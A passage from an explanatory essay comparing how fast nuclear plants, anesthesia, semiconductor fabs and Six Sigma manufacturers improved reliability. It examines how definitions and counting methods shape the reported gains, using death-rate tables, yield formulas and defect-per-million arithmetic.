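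Precursors often involve equipment problems that don't show up in scram counts. Only two of the ten identified in 2024 began with a scram. Six involved emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails and otherwise sit idle, so a broken one doesn't interrupt normal operation. The 16 diesel generator precursors in 2022–2024 tied the record for a three-year period, set in 1990–1992. A drop in scrams means plants need their backup equipment less often, but it doesn't show whether that equipment would work.

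Engineers estimate the likelihood of core damage from the failure rates of parts, as aircraft makers do, and from the frequency of events that could start an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that the industry's average estimate fell tenfold from the early 1990s, or one nine, but part of that drop came from changes in the models. To remove this effect, the institute ran the NRC's models of six types of plant twice, once with failure data from before the mid-1990s reforms and once with current data.

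The estimated frequency of core damage fell 2.7-fold to 6.8-fold, with an average of 4.3-fold, or 0.6 of a nine in nearly 30 years. Scrams per operating hour fell by a similar factor, 4.6, between 1992 and 2019. This is weak confirmation because scram frequency is an input to the models used to estimate core damage. Fewer initiating events cut the estimates threefold on average, and more reliable components cut them about twofold.

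With current data, the six estimates average about one core-damage event in 90,000 reactor-years. The US fleet operates for around 86 reactor-years a year, so this average implies about one event every thousand years. The fleet's record is too short to show whether that is right.

### Did the nine pay for itself?

INPO was cheap to run, with a 1985 budget of $44 million, or less than half a million dollars for each of roughly 100 reactors. Utilities spent more on training, simulators and better equipment, but it is hard to tell how much of that they would have spent anyway.

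But plants also produced far more electricity. The median plant could deliver 62.7% of its maximum output in 1980, 91.1% in 2000 and 93.4% in 2018. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the increase from 1980 to 2018 is 2.7 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $80 million at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour.

Fewer scrams can explain only part of this gain, because refueling outages are also about a third as long as they were in the 1990s, which saves weeks each time. The share of time lost to forced outages fell from 5.2% in 1999 to 1.3% in 2008, a gain worth about $10 million a year for the same reactor. That would pay for a lot of training and maintenance, so the improvement plausibly paid for itself, even without counting any accidents it prevented.

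Adding another nine would now save plants less money. According to NukeWorker, reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram, which costs a 1,000-megawatt plant up to $8 million in lost sales. But a reactor now scrams only about once every two years, so a tenfold cut would save such a plant at most $3.4 million a year. It would prevent only a fifteenth as many scrams as the same cut would have in the late 1970s.

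## Did anesthesia become ten times safer, or more, or not at all?

Anesthesia has a reputation for adding nines much faster than airlines or nuclear plants. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, praised it as the exception in a profession that had done little about its errors. The institute wrote that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to one per 200,000 or 300,000, a claim that the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation reprinted in its newsletter (APSF, 1999). An anesthetic here means one patient's anesthesia for one operation. If those figures are right, anesthesia gained 1.6 to 1.8 nines in less than 20 years, or about one nine per decade, three times the pace of airline safety.

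Ellison Pierce, the foundation's executive director, made a more modest claim in *Can reporting accidents make a difference?* He believed that the death rate had fallen from one per 10,000 to one per 200,000 in about 15 years, which is 12 years per nine.

### Where the figures came from

The first large count, by Beecher and Todd (1954) in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, found a much higher rate. They reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals in 1948–1952 and attributed one death in every 1,560 patients to anesthesia, or 64 per 100,000. They compared the toll with that of polio, which killed fewer than half as many people in 1952.

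Later counts came close to the institute's starting point of two deaths per 10,000. A private practice in Massachusetts had 15 deaths in 69,291 anesthetics from 1955 to 1964, or 2.16 per 10,000, and Harrison found 2.2 per 10,000 in South Africa for 1967–1976. The anesthesiologist Richard Keenan gives both figures in *From the Literature* (1990), his review of a study by Zeitlin. He also cites surveys from Finland, Canada and France that still found one to two deaths per 10,000 around 1980.

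The institute's second figure has a weaker basis. *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) found that the institute's reference did not identify the studies behind the figure. The lowest rate in the literature Lagasse collected was one in 200,200, from a 1989 review of Harvard's teaching hospitals. That review counted only deaths of fairly healthy patients during the operation that were reported to the hospitals' insurer and that reviewers blamed on anesthesia alone. It covered operations in the 1970s and 1980s. If the institute relied on this review, as Lagasse suspected, its "after" figure was no more recent than its "before" figure.

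A British inquiry published in 1987 found about the same low rate for deaths due to anesthesia alone, as Zeitlin pointed out in his reply to Keenan. Counts from around that time that used broader definitions gave rates 20 to 40 times higher. The choice of definition therefore changed the rate by 1.3 to 1.6 nines, nearly as much as the claimed improvement.

Zeitlin's own estimate had similar problems. He counted 31 insurance claims for deaths due to anesthesia in Massachusetts from 1977 to 1984. The insurer kept no count of operations, so he assumed that each anesthesiologist gave 800 anesthetics a year, for a total of 1.92 million. That gave 0.16 deaths per 10,000, about 13 times lower than in the private practice two decades earlier. Keenan objected that the denominator was an estimate and that not every death leads to a claim. In hospitals that Lagasse studied later, only 3 of 14 deaths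 involving an anesthesia error led to legal action. If families in Massachusetts sued as rarely, the true rate was about 0.75 per 10,000 and the improvement was only threefold.

### Lagasse's objection

Lagasse also had his own data from two university hospital networks in New York. Staff reported every death within two days of a procedure, and a committee of anesthesiologists decided whether an error by the anesthesia staff had contributed. The committee found one such death per 12,641 anesthetics at the suburban network in 1992–1994, and one per 13,322 at the urban network in 1995–1999. These rates are 15 to 24 times as high as the institute's figures for the same decade.

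The combined data show how much the definition matters. Every row of this table covers the same hospitals and years.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| An anesthesia error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 |
| An anesthesia error was a major contributor | 4 | 1 in 46,118 |
| An anesthesia error contributed, and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,490 |
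| The same, counting only fairly healthy patients | 1 | 1 in 126,711 |

Going from the second row to the last adds almost exactly one nine, though no patient received better care. Lagasse noted that even the one death in the last row would not have met the Harvard criteria, so his hospitals had no deaths by that standard.

He then collected 23 published rates of anesthesia-related death from 1955 to 1992. They ranged from one in 1,388 to one in 85,708, a spread of 1.8 nines. He plotted them on the kind of chart that factories use to monitor defects, and found far more scatter than chance would produce but no trend. He attributed much of the scatter to differences in definitions and reporting, and concluded that the evidence did not support the claimed decline.

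Other data from the 1990s support his doubts about the level. *Anesthetic-related Cardiac Arrest and Its Mortality* (Newland, Ellis and colleagues, 2002) covers 72,959 anesthetics at another US teaching hospital. Cardiac arrests attributable to anesthesia killed 0.55 patients per 10,000 anesthetics, or one in 18,000.

His case that the death rate stayed flat is weaker. Scatter caused by inconsistent definitions can hide a real decline as easily as create a false one. His two periods were also only four years apart. At aviation's pace of 30 years per nine, the death rate would have fallen by about a quarter in that time, which is too small a change to detect from 3 deaths in one period and 11 in the other.

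### Sicker patients and shared blame

A crude death rate can also understate progress, because surgeons now operate on people they would once have turned away. Anesthesiologists grade patients from 1 (healthy) to 5 (not expected to live another day). In a French national survey for 1999, there were 0.4 anesthesia-related deaths per 100,000 anesthetics in grade 1 and 55 in grade 4, a difference of 2.1 nines. A small shift toward sicker patients can therefore cancel out a large improvement in care.

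*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anesthetics and found that patients had become sicker over the decades. It separated deaths caused by anesthesia alone from those to which anesthesia contributed.

| Deaths per million anesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
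|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by anesthesia alone | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Anesthesia contributed | 650 | 323 | 143 |
| All deaths around the time of surgery | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 |

The last row shows a ninefold fall, and it is useful because counting these deaths doesn't require deciding who was to blame. But the fall also reflects better surgery, antibiotics and intensive care. The rate also depends on the mix of patients. According to Bainbridge and colleagues' figures for each grade, replacing 2% of patients in grade 1 with patients in grade 4 would add about 1,200 deaths per million, doubling the most recent rate.

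Deaths due to anesthesia alone fell tenfold, but mostly before the period in which the institute said anesthesia became safer. From the 1970s–80s to the 1990s–2000s, these deaths fell by only a third, while deaths to which anesthesia contributed fell by more than half. Only richer countries improved, and in poorer ones the rate of deaths to which anesthesia contributed rose from 326 to 467 per million, though these countries had few early studies and may have operated on more emergencies.

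It is hard to decide whether anesthesia contributed to a death. Hall and Dutton (2014), in *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?*, give the example of a patient who has a fatal heart attack the day after surgery. The cause could be the anesthesiologist's control of blood pressure, the stress of the operation, a nurse's failure to give a drug, or the patient's existing disease. *Perianesthetic death* reported that, in 46,378 anesthetics at a Japanese university hospital, anesthesia caused no deaths but contributed to ten.

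France provides the best evidence that anesthesia deaths fell rapidly after 1980, because researchers surveyed the whole country twice. They found that anesthesia-related deaths were about ten times rarer in 1999 than in 1978–1982. But the earlier survey followed patients after their operations, while the later one started from death certificates and asked the doctors involved what had happened, so it could miss deaths that nobody had linked to surgery.

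Death certificates alone are less reliable still. American certificates for 1999–2005 yield 8.2 anesthesia-related deaths per million surgical discharges, or one in 122,000, but this counts only deaths in which the certifying doctor recognized and recorded the role of anesthesia. Recorded rates can also swing implausibly. *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the United States* reports that deaths recorded under surgical complications of all kinds rose from 3.4 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 7.9 in 2021, then fell to 3.2 in 2024. The pandemic and changes in how doctors completed certificates are likelier explanations than such large changes in the danger of surgery itself.

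### What might have made anesthesia safer?

Anesthetic drugs can stop a patient's breathing, and the brain survives only minutes without oxygen. Many of the safety measures are therefore meant to keep oxygen flowing or to warn quickly when it stops.

Manufacturers changed the gas fittings so that each hose fits only its own supply, which keeps a hurried technician from connecting another gas in place of oxygen. They also made knobs that anesthesiologists can tell apart by touch. These changes remove a whole class of error without requiring anyone to be more careful.

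Harvard's nine hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists soon followed. According to Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, the society's standards first required a qualified anesthetist to be present throughout, along with a heart monitor and checks on breathing. The society later added the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The capnograph can therefore reveal that a breathing tube has gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe.

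Anesthesiologists chose their priorities partly from closed claims, which are insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. They looked for recurring causes, as crash investigators do in aviation, a field anesthesiologists often take as a model. A 1990 analysis found that breathing problems accounted for 35% of claims, and that better monitoring could have prevented most of them. The files don't record how many patients had anesthesia, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they are a good guide to what to fix.

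These measures probably helped, but they can't explain most of the long decline. Bainbridge and colleagues note that deaths were already falling before the safety campaigns of the 1980s, and suggest that better training, drugs and techniques were among the causes. The studies they reviewed weren't detailed enough to separate the effects of each.

The most direct test of a single safety measure was a Danish trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often and gave more oxygen. Fewer of their patients showed signs that the heart was getting too little blood (12, compared with 26). But 10% of patients with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Equal numbers in each group died in hospital. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative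 monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones and found no evidence that oximeters improved patients' outcomes.

The Danish trial is good evidence that oximeters don't greatly reduce complications overall, at least in a rich country with attentive staff. It was far too small to test whether they prevent deaths from anesthesia. At one to two such deaths per 10,000 patients, the two groups together would have had only two to four. Reliably detecting a tenfold cut from one death in 10,000 would take about 200,000 patients, and detecting a halving would take nearly a million. Almost a fifth of the anesthesiologists in the trial said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event. They may be right, but this is their impression rather than a count of events avoided.

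### How many years did a nine take?

The answer depends on which counts we compare. In the table, we treat the three periods in Bainbridge and colleagues' data as centered on 1960, 1980 and 2000.

| Comparison | Period | Improvement | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine's claim | Early 1980s to late 1990s | 40- to 60-fold | About 10 |
| French national surveys | 1978–1982 to 1999 | 10-fold | 19 |
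| Bainbridge and colleagues, anesthesia alone | 1960 to 2000 | 10.5-fold | 39 |
| Beecher and Todd to Lagasse | 1950 to 1996 | 8.4-fold | 50 |
| Bainbridge and colleagues, anesthesia contributed | 1960 to 2000 | 4.5-fold | 61 |

Bainbridge and colleagues' method of weighting studies makes progress look slower than simply dividing total deaths by total anesthetics, which gives 34 years per nine for deaths caused by anesthesia alone and 43 for deaths to which it contributed. Anesthesia in rich countries probably gained about one nine between the 1950s and the 1990s, a pace similar to or somewhat slower than aviation's. Even Lagasse's own rate, compared with Beecher and Todd's, implies nearly that much. The further gain of more than one and a half nines after 1980 comes mostly from changed definitions.

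Progress since 2000 looks slower still. The newest large national count is *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists. Australian state committees found that anesthesia caused or contributed to 164 deaths in about 10.5 million anesthetics in 2018–2020, or one in 64,000. The rate in 2000–2002 was about one in 56,000. At that pace, adding a nine would take 310 years. However, the change is small enough to be due to chance, and different states contributed data each time.

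Only 30 of the 164 deaths were due to anesthesia alone, a rate of one in 350,000, which is better than the Institute of Medicine's figure. ANZCA's own summary of key findings mistakenly gives this rate as one in 64,000, which is the rate for all 164 deaths, and so understates reliability by 0.7 of a nine. The committees may also classify deaths differently, since New South Wales reported 23 of the 30 but has less than half the population covered.

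The remaining deaths may be difficult to prevent. Half of the 30 followed the inhalation of stomach contents, and another nine were from severe allergic reactions, which are hard to predict. Of all 164 deaths, 82% were in patients over 70, and in 68% the committees found nothing the anesthetist should have done better. If the committees are right, preventing the other 32% would add less than 0.2 of a nine.

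## How did chip factories cut defects when every new process started over?

Chip makers can count failures better than hospitals can, because they know how many chips they made and test every one. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are now usually 300 mm across. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps that add, pattern and remove layers of material, and then a saw cuts it into chips. Every two or three years the leading manufacturers introduce a new process with smaller features, and yields start low again.

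### How defects determine yield

A speck of dust can ruin a chip in several ways. As Boning (2008) explains in *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, a conducting particle may join two neighboring wires, and a particle in the path of a wire may break it or leave it thin. A chip with a thin wire may pass its tests and fail months later, because the current gradually pushes metal atoms out of the narrow spot. Other particles land where they do no harm. The defect density, D, is the number of fatal particles per square centimeter.

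If fatal defects land at random, a chip with area A has A × D of them on average. Divide the chip into n tiny patches. Each patch contains a defect with probability of about AD/n, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. This is Lusser's rule again, with patches of silicon as the parts. As the patches get smaller, the expression approaches

Y = e^(−A × D),

where Y is the yield. For a chip of 1 cm², a defect density of 1 gives 37% good chips, 0.1 gives 90% and 0.01 gives 99%. Once most chips work, each tenfold cut in defect density adds about one nine.

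According to Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, this simple law works well when chips are small or average less than one defect each. For large chips it predicts too few good ones, because real defects cluster. A second defect on a dead chip does no further damage, so clustered defects kill fewer chips than scattered ones. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs allowed for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. In the version that engineers usually call Murphy's model, the density ranges from zero to twice the average, with values near the average the most common. The yield is then

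Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)².

| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip, simple law | 1 cm² chip, Murphy | 8 cm² chip, simple law | 8 cm² chip, Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 68% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 92% |

An 8 cm² chip is about as big as factories can print in one piece, and many AI processors are nearly that size. For chips this large, the two formulas differ a lot when defects are common but hardly at all when they are rare. Murphy's range of densities was a convenient guess. Leachman describes a more flexible formula with an extra parameter for how much defects cluster, but a factory needs detailed defect data to set that parameter, so many use Murphy's instead.

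### Defect densities since the 1990s

Researchers at Berkeley surveyed chip factories around the world from 1991 to 2000, and in 2002–2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund studied plants at five companies. The combined data cover four generations of logic chips, from 500 to 180 nanometers (nm). Between 1995 and 2002, factories steadily improved their yields within each generation, but each generation generally started with a lower yield than the one before and still had a lower yield when it matured.

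Later figures come from scattered sources. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2005), part of a roadmap that chip makers and their suppliers drew up together, gives the industry's targets. Cutress's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (2020) reports two figures from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, disclosed a figure for its 18A process in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields*. The two figures for 2026 are weaker evidence, since one is an analyst's estimate in TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* and the other is a press report about Intel's next process, 14A, in Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch*.

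| Date | Process | Defects per cm² | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 11 products, 130 to 350 nm | 0.06 to 1.44, median 0.19 | Estimated from yields, background defects only |
| 2005–2020 | Processors | 0.22 | Objective |
| About 2019 | TSMC 7 nm | 0.09 | Nine months into mass production |
| August 2020 | TSMC 5 nm | 0.10 to 0.11 | Early mass production |
| September 2024 | Intel 18A | 0.40 | Before mass production |
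| Mid-2026 | Intel 18A | 0.1 to 0.2 | Analyst's estimate, in mass production |
| June 2026 | Intel 14A | 0.5 | About two years before mass production |

From the median product in 2002–2003 to TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, defect density fell by less than half, at a pace of almost 70 years per nine. But Leachman's survey figures leave out losses that follow a pattern, such as dead chips around the edge of a wafer, and TSMC's may include them. If we convert all the losses in the survey into defects, the median rises to 0.75 and the pace becomes 20 years per nine. The pace therefore depends mostly on what counts as a defect. By either count, the best plant in the survey had already achieved a defect density of 0.06 to 0.09 on an old 350 nm process.

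Yields are even harder to compare when the chip size isn't given. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported a 70% yield, which would mean 0.36 defects per cm² on a 1 cm² chip but only 0.1 on a 3.6 cm² chip. Unless Intel was describing a fairly large chip, the analyst's estimate for 18A was too optimistic.

### Running to stand still

Defects per square centimeter also leave out much of the progress, because smaller features make smaller particles harmful. A particle 20 nm wide can bridge a 15 nm gap between two wires but not a 90 nm one. Small particles are more common than large ones. By the roadmap's formula, halving the size of the smallest harmful particle quadruples the number of harmful particles, so to keep that number constant, each machine may shed only a quarter as many particles of any given size.

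ITRS kept its target at 0.22 defects per cm² from 2005 to 2020, but it expected the smallest harmful particle to shrink from 45 to 7 nm. It also expected the number of patterned layers to rise from 33 to 39, so each layer could contribute fewer defects. To keep yield constant, ITRS calculated, the limit on particles of at least 45 nm left by a plasma etcher would have to fall from 728 per square meter of wafer in 2005 to 15 in 2020. That is a 49-fold reduction, or 1.7 nines in 15 years.

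TSMC's 5 nm process had about half the target defect density in 2020. If the formula is right, its machines had to be roughly 100 times as clean as those of a 2005 factory that just met the target, a pace of one nine every 7.5 years. This estimate is rough because ITRS extrapolated the particle limits from surveys done in 1997–2000, and because factories can also reduce defects by using fewer steps.

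At 5 nm, TSMC reduced the number of steps that could introduce defects. *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* (Cutress, 2019) estimates that TSMC's 7 nm process used 90 to 95 masks, the stencils that pattern each layer, while its 5 nm process used 75 to 80. Extreme ultraviolet light prints finer detail, so one mask can replace four or five. Defects from separate steps add up, so if every mask contributed equally, using fewer masks would alone have cut defects by about 16%, or 0.08 of a nine. Although the 5 nm process had to start over, by 2021 its yields were better than any the 7 nm family had reached, according to *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021).

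Failures per transistor fall as transistors shrink, even if the number of defects per square centimeter stays the same. At the highest densities Cutress gives, a square centimeter holds about 9.6 billion transistors at 7 nm and 17.7 billion at 5 nm. Between those two processes, TSMC went from one fatal defect per 107 billion transistors to one per 169 billion, a gain of 0.2 of a nine, while defects per square centimeter rose slightly. Both rates are about 11 nines per transistor. But phone buyers care whether the whole chip works, and designers have used the smaller transistors mainly to put more of them on each chip.

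### The pace within one process

Leachman measured how quickly the five companies reduced yield losses after starting a new process. To compare plants fairly, he calculated the loss for a standard chip of 0.5 cm².

| Process | First wafers | Months until the first plant cut losses to 50% | Months until the first plant cut losses to 20% | Average fall in losses per month | Months per halving | Years per nine |
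|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | November 1995 | 16 | 55 | 4.4% | 15 | 4.3 |
| 250 nm | April 1997 | 22 | 61 | 4.0% | 17 | 4.7 |
| 180 nm | May 1999 | 24 | 36 | 6.5% | 10 | 2.9 |

The last column is an extrapolation, because cutting losses from 50% to 20% adds only 0.4 of a nine. Leachman notes that when he included wafers rejected at testing, the plants seemed unable to get losses on the standard chip below 10%, even on mature processes. They therefore didn't quite reach one nine for a chip of that size. Plants also varied widely around the averages. On the 180 nm process, the fastest cut losses by 12% a month and the slowest by 2.1%.

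Recent processes have improved at least as quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's 7 nm process went from about 0.33 defects per cm² three quarters before mass production to 0.09 three quarters after it began. Defect density therefore halved about every ten months, or 2.7 years per nine. The 5 nm process started from about the same level and took roughly a year to reach 0.10 to 0.11, halving about every seven months. Intel's 18A appears to have taken between 10 and 21 months per halving, depending on where in the analyst's range its defect density ended up.

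The starting point for TSMC's 5 nm process is uncertain, though. In December 2019 the company announced that a small test chip had an average yield of 80%, from which Cutress calculated a defect density of 1.27. That is nearly four times the figure Tom's Hardware reported for a few months earlier. If both 1.27 and the August 2020 figure were right, defects would have halved every two to three months, which seems too fast. The test results may have been old by the time TSMC presented them.

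Intel puts the industry's average yield improvement on a new process at about 7% a month, according to OC3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. This figure isn't comparable with Leachman's, which measures the monthly fall in losses. If the yield grows by 7% of its current value each month, it takes about a year to rise from 30% to 70%. By the simple law, the defect density falls 3.4-fold over that year, halving every seven months, whatever the size of the chip.

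The newest processes are said to be improving faster still. Two quarters before TSMC's 2 nm process entered mass production in late 2025, its defect density was lower than that of the 3, 5 and 7 nm processes at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC didn't publish the values. Intel's chief financial officer said in August 2026 that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, about 16 years earlier. However, Intel may now count different things as defects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. 14A's reported defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 was 0.4 to 0.7 of a nine behind the estimate for 18A.

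### How engineers find the defects

Engineers call this process yield learning, and it starts with inspection. Scanners examine a sample of wafers at several points in the factory, and comparing two scans of the same wafer shows which defects appeared between them. Engineers then lay the scans over a map of the chips that failed the final test. This shows how often each type of defect ruins a chip, known as its "kill rate", so they can ignore the harmless types.

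Chip factories can't inspect everything closely. The roadmap for 2005 required scanners looking for the smallest defects, about 40 nm wide, to cover at least 300 cm² an hour. At that speed, scanning one 300 mm wafer takes almost two and a half hours. Scanners for mass production had to be ten times as fast, but they only had to find defects twice as wide.

Some faults don't show up in a scan, so engineers also put test structures in the narrow strips between chips, where the saw will later cut. Electrical measurements on these structures can reveal a broken wire or a bad transistor while the wafer is still in production. Memory also helps engineers locate faults, because its cells form a regular grid and a test can show exactly which one has failed.

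The pattern of failures across a wafer is often the best clue to their cause. Leachman lists bull's-eyes, doughnuts, checkerboards and bands of dead chips around the edge. A checkerboard suggests a fault in the printing equipment, which exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, while rings may come from a badly calibrated machine. Engineers then look up which machines the bad wafers had in common. If 20 bad wafers all went through the same etcher, and the good wafers went through others, that etcher is probably the cause. To confirm this, they may cut open a failed chip and look at the damage under a microscope.

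Because defects from different steps add up, engineers can also calculate which repair will help most. Suppose a process has 0.5 defects per cm², of which one etching step causes 0.1. Eliminating the etching defects would raise the yield of a 1 cm² chip from 61% to 67%.

A wafer can take months to go through the whole factory. To find out sooner whether a repair worked, engineers use short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the few steps under study and then straight to testing. Bell's engineers also sped up learning when they deliberately put faults into telephone switches. ITRS warned that longer processes would leave time for fewer rounds of learning in each generation.

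These methods find some causes more easily than others. One company told Leachman, "We work on the problems that we can see." Particles are easier to see than small errors in the shape or alignment of a circuit, but patterned losses exceeded random ones in 8 of the 11 products in his table. Most of the companies found that yields rose when they printed all of a wafer's critical layers through the same lens, though they couldn't trace the gain to any one kind of failure.

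### Effort, volume and moving house

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that learning in chip making comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Economists had previously treated it as an automatic result of making more. TSMC emphasizes volume, and says that making more chips, and more kinds of chip, speeds up the fall in defects. The two views are compatible, because more wafers produce more failures to study, but yields improve only if engineers trace those failures and fix the causes.

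Starting a new process wastes some of this work. Manufacturers often develop a process in one plant and mass-produce chips in another. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn is specific to the first plant, so the company loses it in the move. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, conclude that success depends on reproducing complex routines in the new plant. Even copying them perfectly wouldn't avoid a restart, because a new process also brings new materials and structures. Intel's 14A process, for example, combines a new version of the company's transistor, a new way of supplying power from the back of the chip, and a new generation of printing machine, according to TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026).

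### What did the nines cost?

A leading factory cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more today. Most of the money pays for smaller transistors and more output rather than reliability. Frumusanu reports, for example, that TSMC planned to quadruple its 5 nm capacity between 2020 and 2023. A single purchase often serves several purposes. Factories need extreme ultraviolet machines to print finer features, but the same machines also raise yields by replacing several steps with one, so there is no obvious way to divide their cost between the two purposes.

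The cost of inspection is easier to attribute to reliability, and it is fairly low. The ITRS target was to keep the cost of an ordinary scan at about 8 cents per cm², or $55 for a 300 mm wafer, through 2020, even though scanners would have to find much smaller defects. This excludes engineers' time and cleaner machines, which probably cost much more.

The benefit is easier to calculate than the cost. Tom's Hardware gives a possible price of $20,000 for an advanced wafer, which has room for about 625 phone chips of 1 cm² or about 62 AI chips of 8 cm². (The article counts 587 good phone chips at a yield of 68.2%, but that yield gives 426.) With Murphy's formula, the wafer cost of each good chip would be:

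| Defects per cm² | Phone chip | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $47 | $3,600 |
| 0.1 | $35 | $680 |
| 0.01 | $32 | $350 |

Cutting defects tenfold from 0.1 would save $3 on a phone chip but $330 on an AI chip, almost half its cost. The real saving on AI chips would be smaller, because their makers include spare circuits and can sell many chips that have a defect.

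## Did Six Sigma manufacturers reach 3.4 defects per million?

In 1987 Motorola, which made radios, pagers and cellular phones as well as chips, told all these businesses to improve quality tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four, and to reach "Six Sigma" by 1992. Motorola (1987) told its shareholders that this meant a product or service that is 99.9997% perfect, or more exactly, 3.4 defects per million, which is about five and a half nines. Some of Motorola's operations reached this level, but in 1995 the company as a whole was still almost one nine short of it.

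Motorola was under pressure from Japanese competitors. It had sold its television business to Matsushita in 1974, and within 18 months Matsushita had cut defects from about 125 per 100 sets to 25 with the same workforce, according to Process Excellence Network's *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma*. In 1981 Motorola began a five-year drive to improve quality tenfold, which is equivalent to adding one nine. NIST's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Winner* reports that it succeeded, but managers had decided that this pace was too slow.

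The new schedule required the fastest improvement in its final year. If Motorola started at 6,210 defects per million, a level its engineers called four sigma, it would have had to reach 621 by 1989, 62 by 1991 and 3.4 by 1992. It would have needed to add half a nine a year for the first four years and 1.3 nines in the fifth.

### Where the 3.4 comes from

Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a process varies around its average. Suppose a machine cuts rods that should be 100 mm long, and the customer accepts anything from 99.4 to 100.6 mm. If the lengths follow a bell-shaped normal curve with an average of 100 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, both limits are six standard deviations from the average, and about two rods per billion will fall outside them.

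Now suppose the tool wears and the average drifts to 100.15 mm. The upper limit is then 4.5 standard deviations away, and 3.4 rods per million will be too long. Motorola's target is based on a drift of this size, 1.5 standard deviations.

| Distance from target to each limit | Defects per million, no drift | Defects per million, drift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 2,700 | 66,800 |
| 4 sigma | 63 | 6,210 |
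| 5 sigma | 0.6 | 233 |
| 6 sigma | 0.002 | 3.4 |

Quality Digest credits the idea of Six Sigma to Bill Smith, a Motorola reliability engineer. Six Sigma allows for drift because engineers had found that the average of a batch process moves by up to about 1.5 standard deviations over time, according to *The ECCO System*, a study of management that draws on a May 1991 Motorola briefing.

There is no reason every process should drift that much. A six-sigma process would make 0.3 defects per million with a drift of one standard deviation and 32 with a drift of two, so half a standard deviation more or less drift changes the result by about one nine.

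Pyzdek, in *Motorola's Six Sigma Program*, objects that the allowance is too generous. Factories plot regular samples on control charts, and he argues that a single sample will easily reveal a drift of 1.5 standard deviations. That depends on the sample's size. With the usual chart limits, a sample of five rods would reveal the drift about 64% of the time, but a sample of one would reveal it only 7% of the time. Pyzdek is right that a factory with good charts should not run for long with its average so far off.

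The allowance can also be too small. It is a multiple of the standard deviation, so it shrinks whenever variation does, even if the actual drift stays the same. Suppose the rods originally had a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, so that the limits were three sigma away and the allowance was 0.3 mm. Halving the standard deviation makes this nominally a six-sigma process and cuts the allowance to 0.15 mm. But if tool wear still moves the average by 0.3 mm, the machine will make 1,350 bad rods per million, about 400 times the advertised rate.

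The assumption that the process follows a normal curve is even weaker. Even if it does near the average, a few dozen measurements can't show whether it does 4.5 standard deviations away. If someone loads the wrong material once in every 100,000 rods, the factory will make ten bad rods per million, however little the others vary.

### Counting opportunities

Most of Motorola's figures came from counting defects, not from measuring variation. To compare simple products with complicated ones, and factories with billing departments, the company divided the defects in each unit by the number of opportunities for a defect:

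defects per million opportunities = defects per unit ÷ opportunities per unit × 1,000,000.

A factory can lower its defect rate per million opportunities by counting more opportunities in each product. Suppose inspectors find 100 defects in 1,000 radios, or 0.1 per radio. If each radio has 500 parts and solder joints, and the factory counts each as one opportunity, the rate is 200 per million. But a part can be missing, wrong, damaged, crooked or back to front. If the factory counts five opportunities for each part and joint, the rate drops to 40 per million, a gain of 0.7 of a nine. The radios are the same, and if the defects are scattered at random, almost one in ten still has at least one. With the same number of defects, the factory could reach the Six Sigma rate of 3.4 per million by counting about 29,400 opportunities per radio.

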